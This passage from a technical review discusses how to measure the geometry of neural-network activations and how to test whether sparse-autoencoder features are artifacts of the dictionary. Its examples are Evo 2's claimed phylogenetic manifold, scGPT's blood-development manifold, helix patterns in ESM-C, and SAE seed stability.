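The distances and angles between activations don't depend on the choice of dictionary. They show how a network arranges the values of a concept, and whether that arrangement could fit along a single direction.

### Measuring shape without a dictionary

The *Gram matrix* is a table of the similarity between every pair of activations. To compute it, one subtracts the average activation and takes the cosine between each pair of results:

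$$G_{ij} = \frac{(\mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot(\mathbf{x}_j - \bar{\mathbf{x}})}{\|\mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|\,\|\mathbf{x}_j - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|}$$

Without the subtraction, a large component that all activations share would push every cosine towards 1. Rotating the activations can change the participation ratio but leaves the matrix the same, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles.

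Such measures can also compare networks whose neurons don't correspond to each other. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) reports that scGPT and Geneformer have similar broad arrangements of genes, such as which genes are near each other, but different coordinates for individual genes. *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome* (Wu, 2026) reports a strong linear correspondence between two DNA models, Evo 2 and GenomeOcean, the latter trained on DNA from environmental samples. When independently trained networks share a geometry, it probably comes from the data rather than from accidents of training.

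The *local dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to state a position close to a given point. If N(r) is the number of activations within a small distance r of the point, then

$$N(r) \propto r^{d}$$

and d is the local dimension. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. If d is lower than the number of dimensions the whole shape spans, as it is for a circle, the shape is probably curved. The estimate depends on the range of r, because at distances smaller than the noise any set of points seems to fill the whole space.

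*Path distance* measures how far apart two activations are along the shape that the activations form. Each activation is linked to its K nearest neighbours, usually with the smallest K that leaves no group cut off, and the path distance is the total length of the links on the shortest route between the two. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Monday and Tuesday are 0.87 apart. Monday and Thursday are 1.95 apart in a straight line and 2.60 apart along the links between neighbouring days, so only the path distance is three times the distance from Monday to Tuesday.

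The graph is the weak point because one wrong link across a gap can shorten many paths. Researchers often have to remove such links by hand.

### Testing whether a shape can be split

Points that vary along two directions may still be two separate, simple features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction.

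Real data rarely fits either case exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close it comes. For a feature **f** in two dimensions, the *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between its two coordinates, a and b, over all rotations:

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b)$$

It is 0 if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. The *ε-mixture index* is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band:

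$$M_\varepsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\; P\Big(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

Here **v** and c set the direction and position of the band, and ε, which Engels and colleagues set to 0.1, sets its width. A high mixture index means that many points lie almost on one line, so the feature is likely to be a simpler one. Engels and colleagues try 1,000 rotations to find the separability index and use gradient descent to find the mixture index. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

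The values below are for ideal points without noise.

| Arrangement in the plane | Separability index | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| Round cloud with two independent coordinates | 0 | 0.08 |
| Two features of varying strength, equally common and never active together | Above 0 | At least 0.5 |
| Seven equally common days on a circle | 1.95 bits | 0.29 |

On the circle, knowing one coordinate narrows the day down to at most two under any rotation of the axes, so the separability index is high. No band of this width holds more than two of the seven days. If the seven days had seven directions at right angles to each other, one band could hold six of them, and the mixture index in the full space would be 0.86.

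Engels and colleagues used an SAE to isolate the points. They grouped about 25,000 features of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, into 1,000 clusters of features with similar directions. They then combined the two indices into one score for the activations that each cluster reconstructs. The days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. They inspected hundreds of clusters by eye and found few other clear cases, but they do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

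Seven points scattered at random in a plane would often score about as well on the indices, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the days form a circle. The order of the days is separate evidence, since only one of the 360 possible circular orders matches the calendar. Engels and colleagues also gave phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" to the language model Mistral 7B. The "very early" phrase landed on the side of Monday nearer to Sunday, and the "very late" phrase landed on the side nearer to Tuesday, which suggests that the positions between the days have meaning too.

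### Why path distance should follow a concept

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain why distance along a curve might match distance between the values of a concept. They assume that each value has its own point on the curve, that nearby values have nearby points, and that all points have length 1. They also assume that, for values a small distance d apart, cosine similarity depends only on d:

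$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = g(d^2), \qquad g(0)=1,\quad g'(0)<0$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is

$$\|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

A small step d in the concept is therefore a step of length √(−2g′(0)) · d in activation space. Since the factor is the same everywhere, adding up the steps along a path gives

$$\text{length on the curve} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)} \times \text{length in the concept}$$

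The assumption about cosine similarity applies only to small distances. Values that are far apart can have almost any similarity, depending on how the curve bends, so path distance can track a concept where straight-line distance doesn't.

The bends may be useful to the network. If a value is represented along a straight line, the input to a later neuron can only rise or fall steadily with that value. On a curve with coordinates (v, v²), the difference v − v² is largest at v = 0.5, so a later neuron can respond most strongly to values near 0.5. It can therefore be useful to represent a concept in several dimensions even if it has only one degree of freedom.

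Modell and colleagues tested the theory on years in GPT-2 and on dates and colours in an OpenAI text-embedding model. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Recent years were further apart, so distance along the curve was not proportional to the number of years between two points. It became proportional, with a correlation of 0.99, when Modell and colleagues measured years on a logarithmic scale counted back from GPT-2's release in 2019. A logarithmic scale is plausible because people write more about recent years, but they chose it after seeing that the simpler scale failed. Biologists who compare activations with evolutionary or developmental distances have less freedom to choose a scale that fits if they fix those distances beforehand.

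The theorem also doesn't require the network to compute the concept. The path distances will match just as well if the network represents some other property whose small differences are proportional to small differences in the concept. This is the main difficulty with the best-known manifold in a biological model.

### The tree of life in Evo 2

Goodfire's study of bacterial species in Evo 2 used evolutionary distances from the Genome Taxonomy Database. The distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them on the database's tree, which reflects mutations in 120 marker genes.

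Biologists usually build evolutionary trees by comparing versions of the same gene. Doing this to study the network would be circular, because two species with nearly identical copies of a gene would produce nearly identical activations in almost any network, even one that had learned nothing about evolution. Goodfire therefore drew 4,000-base regions at random from each species' genome, independently of the other species, until the regions covered about 5% of the genome. For a genome of four million bases, that is around 50 regions. A region from one species is then unlikely to contain the same gene as a region from another.

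Goodfire took Evo 2's activations at layer 24 of 32, where classifiers predicted taxonomic groups best. It averaged them over the last 2,000 bases of each region, so that every position had at least 2,000 bases of context before it. It then averaged the results over all regions of each species. This should largely cancel out anything specific to one gene and leave what is typical of the whole genome.

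The smallest K that connected all the species was 27. Path distance through this graph rose roughly in proportion to evolutionary distance, except at the largest distances. Nearly all the exceptions involved the Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with no cell walls and very small genomes. Goodfire suggests the graph may not connect this group properly. A fixed K also has different effects across the tree, because a species' 27 neighbours may all belong to one genus where the database has many species but may span large evolutionary gaps where it has few.

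To find the flat part of the representation, Goodfire trained a linear map from the activations to ten dimensions. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, used the same type of loss and wrote it out. With **u** = W(**x** − **b**) as the new coordinates of a species, the predicted distance and the loss are

$$\hat{d}_{ij} = \beta\,\arccos\big(\cos(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{u}_j)\big)$$

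$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i,j}\big(\hat{d}_{ij} - d_{ij}\big)^2 + \alpha\sum_i \big\|W^{+}\mathbf{u}_i + \mathbf{b} - \mathbf{x}_i\big\|^2$$

The first term makes angles between species match their evolutionary distances. The second favors coordinates that can be mapped back to the original activations using W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W. The ten dimensions captured about 70% of the variance between species averages, so the signal is a large part of what distinguishes species at this layer.

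The correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from species used to train the map. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, an activation has 4,096 entries, more than the number of species. A linear map can then usually give every species any ten coordinates, within the limits set by the second term, so the result mainly shows that the tree fits into ten dimensions. The correlation of about 0.9 on held-out clades is better evidence. A clade is a branch of the tree with all its descendants, and in each run Goodfire left out about 20 of them, or 20% of the species. The map therefore had to place groups whose closest relatives were not in its training data.

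Even a correlation of 0.9 may leave errors in the finer branches undetected. Suppose half of all pairs are 2 units apart and the other half are between 0 and 0.4 apart. A map that assigns 2 to every distant pair and 0.2 to every close pair has a correlation above 0.99, but it doesn't show which close relatives belong together. Critics have therefore suggested building a tree from Evo 2's representations and comparing its branches with those of the accepted tree. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) does this for other models, building trees from distances between sequences in each model's latent space and scoring how well their splits match the true tree.

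The replication attempt, *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2*, took four and a half days and used 2,458 species. It found a correlation of 0.379 between path distance and evolutionary distance, compared with Goodfire's 0.78. It also lists Goodfire's rank correlation for plain cosine distance as 0.80, so using path distance seems to make the relationship more linear rather than much stronger.

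The replication's 0.504 in the flat space was measured on the species used to train the map, where a map with so many free parameters should do much better. That score may have more to do with the fitting than with Evo 2. The low path correlation involves no fitting, so it is harder to dismiss. It could be due to differences in the choice of species or to noisier averages, since the replication's notes mention five samples per genome. The replication supports the general pattern but not the size of Goodfire's correlations.

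### Ancestry or DNA composition

Sampling at random removes the similarity between copies of the same gene, but not properties that run through a whole genome. Related bacteria tend to have similar GC content (the share of bases that are G or C), preferences among the codons for an amino acid, and frequencies of short DNA sequences, so these properties correlate with ancestry even though they don't record it.

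Averaging makes such properties easy to read. *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) points out that if the vector at each position represents only the base there, the average over positions is just the base composition. The same holds for longer words. If a network did no more than give each four-base word w its own vector **e**_w, the average for a species would be

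$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_w f_w\,\mathbf{e}_w$$

where f_w is the frequency of the word in the sampled DNA. Distances between species would then depend only on the 256 word frequencies, and they would still follow ancestry to some extent, although nothing in the network concerns evolution.

Goodfire's own results support this concern. A model trained on the genome-wide frequencies of sequences up to four bases long predicted positions in the ten-dimensional space with a correlation of about 0.9. The main direction of variation in that space also correlated with the use of certain codons. Goodfire interprets these signals as a genomic "style", which Evo 2 may infer from context and use to predict the next base, much as a language model adapts to an author's vocabulary. Goodfire also thinks Evo 2 may recognise memorised sequences that identify particular groups.

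A correlation of 0.9 leaves about 19% of the variance unexplained. That remainder could be information about ancestry that word frequencies lack, or it could be noise. Several experiments would help to decide:

- One could train the same ten-dimensional map on word frequencies alone and test it on the same held-out clades. If it also reached 0.9, Evo 2's activations would add little about ancestry.
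- One could give Evo 2 random DNA with the word frequencies of a particular species. If the average landed near that species, composition would be enough to explain its position.
- One could look at species for which composition and ancestry disagree, such as distant relatives with similar GC content, and see which of the two their positions follow.

The Mycoplasmatales may already be a case of the last kind. Their DNA is unusually rich in A and T, and they are the species whose path distances don't match the evolutionary tree. This mismatch would be expected if Evo 2 represented DNA composition, but it could also come from a poorly connected graph, as Goodfire suggests. Building a tree from the activations could settle the question only if that tree were compared with one built from DNA word frequencies.

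Sequence composition currently seems the safer interpretation. Evo 2 represents the kind of genome it is processing in about ten dimensions, and this representation generalises to new clades. The evidence does not show that the model represents how species are related beyond what can be inferred from short DNA words.

### Blood development in scGPT

Kendiukhov similarly claims that scGPT encodes blood cell development on a manifold of eight to ten dimensions. Stem cells, red blood cell precursors and various immune cells occupy different branches, and path distance correlates at 0.835 with developmental distance, such as the number of steps between two cell types.

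The evidence is weaker than for Evo 2. On the original data, the correlation between predicted and actual distances was about 0.50 for held-out donors and 0.38 for held-out branches. It rose to 0.60 and 0.45 on a larger set of 616 groups of cells, but fell to 0.06 for held-out branches in a small set of lung data. Kendiukhov found the manifold through an automated search that had rejected dozens of other hypotheses, which raises the risk that the result is due to chance, although the tests on outside data reduce that risk.

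Kendiukhov also derives the geometry from scGPT's frozen attention weights rather than directly from its activations. The method applies these weights to the expression levels of 1,200 genes, then trains a linear map on known developmental distances. Both steps are linear, so the result is a weighted sum of expression levels, which a map trained directly on expression could in principle also find. The study therefore provides some evidence that scGPT's weights favour useful combinations of genes, but little evidence about where the running network represents a cell's developmental stage.

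*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* found that the embeddings it tested did not have hyperbolic geometry, the kind in which trees fit most naturally. This is also a reason to be careful with the image of a tree, though the result concerns the arrangement of genes, so it doesn't contradict a branching arrangement of cells.

### The alpha helix as a repeating pattern

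The Gram matrix is especially useful for proteins because one can compare the residues of a single chain and look for similar stretches. An independent researcher who calls this the "Gram lens" applied it to ESM-C 300M, EvolutionaryScale's protein language model, and described the results in an informal post. In a protein made mostly of long alpha helices, each residue's activation resembled those of the residues seven places away, fourteen places away, and so on, which produced parallel diagonal stripes in the matrix.

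A feature that is on for helix residues and off elsewhere would produce solid blocks of similarity. A single direction whose strength rises and falls along the chain would produce a checkerboard, because two centred activations in one dimension can only be alike or opposite. Repeating diagonals require at least two dimensions. The researcher concluded that the model defines a helix by this pattern of similarity and not by one linear feature.

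The stripes alone don't show how the network encodes the pattern. The table gives the expected similarity between two residues in a long helix for each of three simple codes, assuming the activations contain only that code.

| Residues apart | Place in the seven-residue repeat, on a circle | Seven separate directions | Face of the helix, on a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
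| 2 | −0.22 | −0.17 | −0.94 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −0.17 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The last column assumes that each residue turns the helix by 100 degrees, as in an ordinary alpha helix, so seven residues make almost two full turns. All three codes produce a stripe at a separation of seven residues, but only the code for the face of the helix also produces stripes at three and four. The post says the representations are far from being at right angles to each other, which is evidence against the code with seven separate directions. It shows images but gives no values. Measuring the average similarity at each separation would be an easy way to compare the other two codes.

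The similarity also fades slowly along the helix, and the reason remains unclear. The activations may contain a separate component for position in the chain, which an SAE could isolate. Alternatively, the plane that holds the pattern may turn along the chain, and an SAE with fixed directions would then need different features for different stretches of the same helix. A code for the face of the helix would produce some fading on its own, since its similarity falls from 0.94 at seven residues to 0.77 at fourteen and 0.50 at twenty-one, but it would also produce a perfect match at eighteen.

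Subtracting the average activation weakens the conclusion that no single direction represents the helix, because it removes anything that all the residues share. In a protein that is nearly all helix, this would include a direction for "helix", if the network had one. Suppose each activation is **h** + **p**ᵢ, where **h** is the same for every helix residue and **p**ᵢ depends on the residue's place in the repeat. The average is about **h**, so only **p**ᵢ remains in the plot. One could find **h** by subtracting an average taken over many kinds of protein instead, or by training a classifier to tell helix residues from others.

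Second, the sequence itself may repeat. In coiled coils, similar amino acids recur every seven residues, so a network that gave each amino acid its own vector would also produce stripes. The post acknowledges that such a pattern can reflect the input rather than anything the network learned. Comparison with a network with shuffled weights, like the one Simon and Zou used as a control for their SAE features, would show how much of the pattern comes from the sequence.

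The stripes are still a reason to be cautious about SAE features. The post compares the stripes with features that other researchers found in ESM-2, and notes that recovering the whole pattern would require collecting every relevant feature.

### Neurons for single positions in a motif

In an online comment, the same researcher briefly described a small convolutional model of bacterial DNA whose neurons were meant to be easy to interpret. The researcher hoped to find one neuron for each of the DNA motifs bound by CRP and FNR, two proteins that switch bacterial genes on and off. Each motif is 22 bases long and reads the same on both strands. Instead, the model had a group of neurons, each active at a single position within the motifs.

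The training task may explain this. A model that predicts bases has to represent both the presence of a CRP site and the current position within it, because the expected base differs by position. A neuron that stayed on for all 22 bases wouldn't indicate the position. The same reasoning applies to the seven-residue repeat in a helix and to the Evo 2 features that fire only on the first or last base of an exon.

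Whether the concept "CRP site" is distributed in this model depends on whether the neurons also respond to other sites. If some of the neurons fire only in CRP sites, any one of them is enough to detect a site, and the concept consists of parts, each with its own direction. If the neurons respond to both CRP and FNR sites, which have similar sequences, telling the two apart could require several neurons. A k-sparse probe would distinguish these cases.

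The observation is weak evidence because it comes without measurements. The researcher also designed the activation function to keep strengths non-negative and of fixed total length, which could itself encourage narrow neurons. But the neurons belong to the model, so an SAE can't have caused the spread.

### Single values, whole concepts and use

If a concept's shape needs more than one dimension, no single direction can represent the whole concept. For example, three equally distant species can't lie on a line, and four need three dimensions. Any representation that preserves the distances in a large evolutionary tree must therefore use several dimensions, whatever dictionary one applies to it.

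Each value on such a shape may still have its own direction. On the circle of days, projecting onto the direction that points at Monday gives 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. But no single direction gives the order of all seven days. Similarly, one direction in Evo 2 might be enough to recognise a particular bacterial family, even though representing the positions of all the families relative to one another takes about ten. Whether a concept is localised can therefore depend on whether the label is family membership or position in the tree.

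Geometry alone also can't show that a network uses the arrangement. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their indices are purely statistical, and they cite work by Hanna and colleagues on a U-shaped arrangement of numbers in GPT-2 that turned out to have no causal role. Engels and colleagues also asked three language models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and editing the circle of days in their activations changed their answers. GPT-2 has a clear circle of days too, but it answered only 8 correctly, about as many as guessing would produce.

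## Retraining the dictionary with other seeds, sizes and labels

Besides measuring activations directly, one can separate the dictionary's effect from the network's by training new dictionaries on the same network. If a kinase domain takes thirty features in one dictionary and three in another, at least part of the spread comes from the dictionary, because the network didn't change.

Retraining can show that a concept's spread across features comes from the dictionary, but it can't fully rule this out. Every SAE either penalises active features or limits their number, so a spread that stays the same after retraining may be a distortion that all the SAEs share. Chanin and colleagues, for instance, found absorption in every SAE they tested.

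### Matching features between seeds

The random seed sets the weights from which an SAE starts training. Two SAEs with different seeds hold their features in different orders, so one has to pair the features up before comparing them. The simplest measure gives each feature j in dictionary A its highest cosine similarity with any feature in dictionary B:

$$s_j = \max_k \cos\big(\mathbf{d}^{A}_j, \mathbf{d}^{B}_k\big)$$

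However, several features in A can have the same nearest neighbour in B. To avoid this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in A with a different feature in B and maximises the average similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder vectors, which determine when each feature fires. They counted a feature as shared if both runs paired it with the same feature, each time with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour instead made almost no difference to the proportion of shared features.

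Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same activations of the small language model Pythia 160M in the same order. The two shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore appear in almost every run, while others almost never reappear.

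Larger dictionaries and more active features per input lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which many researchers use for protein models. These results all come from language models, so the overlap could be higher or lower for protein or DNA models.

A feature that doesn't reappear when the dictionary is retrained with another seed can still have a clear meaning. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A description of it predicted its firing well, although its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. So if a dictionary has no feature for some protein domain, retraining with another seed might still produce one.

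The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2%, 16.9% and 28.9% of features, respectively, matched the largest run, although reconstruction was already close to that run's at 25 million tokens. The shares may be even lower for SAEs trained from different seeds. Two of the paper's three example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same weights.

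The best single feature for a concept predicted it about equally well regardless of the amount of data. This suggests that k-sparse probes can give reproducible scores even when they select different features.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic about stability. They average the similarity of matched features between two dictionaries, and this average reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations with suitable design choices. This doesn't directly contradict the lower figures. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would pass a threshold of 0.7. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

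### Comparing subspaces

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries converge with more data if several conditions hold. One condition is that the loss has a single best dictionary, ignoring the order of the features. A curved manifold can break this condition because many tilings of it may be equally good.

Suppose a concept's values lie evenly on a hollow sphere in four dimensions. Eight features, one in each direction along the four axes, can reconstruct every point exactly. Rotating all eight gives another dictionary with the same reconstruction and the same average penalty. One such rotation turns the four positive axes into

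$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

and the four negative axes into the opposites of these. No feature in the first dictionary now has a cosine above 0.5 with any feature in the second, so none of the eight counts as shared. Yet neither dictionary is worse than the other, and the network hasn't changed.

A circle is less of a problem for this test. If four features are evenly spaced around it, any rotation leaves each within 45 degrees of a counterpart, a cosine of at least 0.71. A dictionary that divided the circle of weekdays among several features would therefore usually look stable, although a feature centred on Monday in one run might be centred between Monday and Tuesday in the next.

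*Principal angles* compare the spaces that two groups of features span, instead of the individual features. Let Q_A be a matrix whose columns have length 1, are at right angles to each other and span the first space, and let Q_B be the same for the second space. The angles θᵢ are given by

$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i\big(Q_A^{\top} Q_B\big)$$

where σᵢ is the i-th largest singular value. The smallest angle, θ₁, is the angle between the two closest directions in the two spaces. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those two, and so on. In the four-dimensional example, Q_AᵀQ_B is a matrix with every entry equal to 0.5 or −0.5. All four of its singular values are 1, so all four angles are zero and the two groups span the same space. If two groups each spanned a plane, and the planes had one direction in common but were tilted by 60 degrees around it, the angles would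 be 0 and 60 degrees.

Large groups of features overlap by chance. For two random r-dimensional spaces within d dimensions, the average cos²θ is r/d. In the smallest ESM-2, which has 320 dimensions, this is 0.09 for groups spanning 30 dimensions and 0.63 for groups spanning 200. A researcher should therefore compare small groups and check the result against random groups from the same dictionaries.

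In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of ambiguity is enough to make features unstable. They simulated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly but not the twenty. The features learned for the plane still spanned more similar spaces across seeds than expected by chance. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary of the results for trained language models, the unstable features there also cluster in low-dimensional spaces that recur across seeds, and these features contribute little to reconstruction.

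Features in a stable space can still have their own directions. The twenty features in the simulation were separate, but the SAEs did not distinguish them. So if the thirty features for a kinase domain change with the seed but still span the same space, the cause could be a curved manifold, joint coding or many simple directions packed into a few dimensions. If the space also changes as much as it does for random groups of features, the dictionary is the more likely cause.

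### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Dictionaries of different sizes are also hard to compare, because a larger one can contain both new information and finer divisions of what the smaller one already represents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, separate the two by *stitching*, which means moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If adding a feature lowers the error, it carries information the smaller SAE missed. If the error rises, the combined SAE represents the same information twice, and the new feature should replace one or more old ones.

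Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues first sort the larger dictionary's features by their similarity to those in the smaller one. They call a feature *novel* if its highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller dictionary is below a threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. They call the rest *reconstruction* features, link each one to all similar features in the smaller dictionary, and swap each linked group as a whole.

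Their GPT-2 dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. The 1,536-feature dictionary had 657 features with no close counterpart in the 768-feature one. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". Where it fired, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary had lost part of what GPT-2 represents about this phrase, so the absence of a feature from a small dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

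Some features in larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues use three colours and three shapes to illustrate how this can happen. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and uses two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and needs only one active feature for the same input. The sparsity penalty favours the second description even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

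The number of features for "blue" then rises from one to three, although the network has not changed. Similarly, a protein dictionary might have features for "kinase" and "bacterial protein" at one size and a feature for "bacterial kinase" at another. If a larger dictionary has more features for kinases, the extra features may combine the concept with others rather than represent more parts of it.

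### Meta-SAEs

If large dictionaries combine simpler concepts, it may be possible to take their features apart again. A *meta-SAE* is an SAE that researchers train on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. It rewrites each direction **d**ⱼ as a sparse sum of more general directions **m**ᵢ:

$$\mathbf{d}_j \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i a_{ji}\,\mathbf{m}_i$$

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 features on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It represented each direction with about four of its features. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with E. The meta-SAE's features resembled those of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from such an SAE and retrained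 the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse.

In a test of whether the parts make sense, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, was given descriptions of a feature's parts and had to pick which of five features the parts belonged to. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong answers were random features, so a rough match of topic would often have been enough.

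The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% may contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A network might also place "Einstein" near "scientist" because the two are related, without building one from the other. The experiment shows that features from a large dictionary often share components, but it does not show that GPT-2 computes with those components.

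*Decode-gLM* (2025), a preprint from the University of Oxford, applies the method to Nucleotide Transformer. Its ordinary SAEs had features for more than 100 functional annotations of DNA, with HIV split across several narrow features. A meta-SAE trained on the SAEs' decoder directions found a more abstract feature, a direction shared by several of the HIV features.

To check that the features came from training, the preprint also probed a copy of the network with random weights, a control similar to the one Simon and Zou used for ESM-2. The control confirmed that Nucleotide Transformer had learned the features from DNA. This makes it unlikely that the HIV features just reflect the composition of the input, but it is little evidence that the network uses the abstract feature. Any group of similar directions has an average, and a meta-SAE can find something close to that average whether or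 not the network uses it.

Training a classifier on the raw activations would be a useful further test. If the shared direction alone predicts all the HIV annotations about as well as the narrow features do together, the first dictionary has probably split a simple concept into several features. If the shared direction predicts them poorly, the narrow features contain distinctions that it lacks.

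The training data could also explain the spread. It was supposed to exclude viral genomes, but *Decode-gLM* found a feature for an enhancer (a DNA segment that boosts gene activity) from cytomegalovirus and traced it to contamination in reference databases. If the HIV sequences entered the data the same way, as a few separate fragments, Nucleotide Transformer may have memorised each fragment without learning a general concept of the virus.

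### Training with labels

An ordinary SAE never sees labels, so it can miss a concept that a single direction would capture. Training a dictionary with labels tests whether such a direction was available. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, did this for the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. Their dictionary reserves one feature for each chosen concept and leaves the rest free. A linear classifier estimates the probability that concept i is present:

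$$\pi_i = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}_i^{\top}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_i\big)$$

The reserved feature fires according to the same vector **w**ᵢ, multiplied by a learned scale. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{labels}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{relations}}$$

The second term penalises wrong predictions. The third penalises conflicts with known relations between the concepts, such as one protein function being a subtype of another. Reconstruction can change the scale of a reserved feature but not **w**ᵢ, which only the labels and relations determine. If the classifier predicts a concept, the method also forces that concept's feature to be at least as strong as the average free feature, because without this constraint the reconstruction relied mostly on the free features.

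Liu and colleagues compared how well dictionaries predict protein function, mainly using labels from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what proteins do and where. The highest F score at any threshold was 0.579 for ProtSAE, 0.537 for a linear probe on the raw activations and 0.444 for the best ordinary SAE. The linear probe had the largest area under the precision–recall curve, at 0.522, followed by ProtSAE at 0.487 and the ordinary SAE at 0.379. They also report ordinary AUCs, but these are hard to interpret because one baseline scored 0.329, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

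The linear probe outperformed the ordinary SAE, which suggests that the SAE's dictionary failed. ESM-2's activations contain information about protein function that a linear probe can recover but that the SAE lost or spread across many features. ProtSAE's success is weaker evidence, because its reserved features are essentially linear probes built into a dictionary.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues may explain why ordinary SAEs miss these directions. When they allowed reconstruction to change the vectors **w**ᵢ, reconstruction improved slightly, but the reserved features became much worse at predicting their concepts. The direction that best predicts a concept therefore differs from the one that best helps rebuild activations, and training an SAE without labels does not favor the more predictive direction.

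Language models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can choose sentences whose concepts they know. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. Each concept is a word in a particular role, such as "chef" as the object. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs and supervised SAEs on six models, then measured how often a concept's feature was stronger on a sentence with the concept than on one without it. Guessing would score 50%.

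| Model | Concept match, TopK | Concept match, supervised | R² of reconstruction, TopK | R² of reconstruction, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 99.99% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8% | 99.4% | 0.979 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 0.971 | 0.998 |
| OLMo2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 0.990 | 0.991 |

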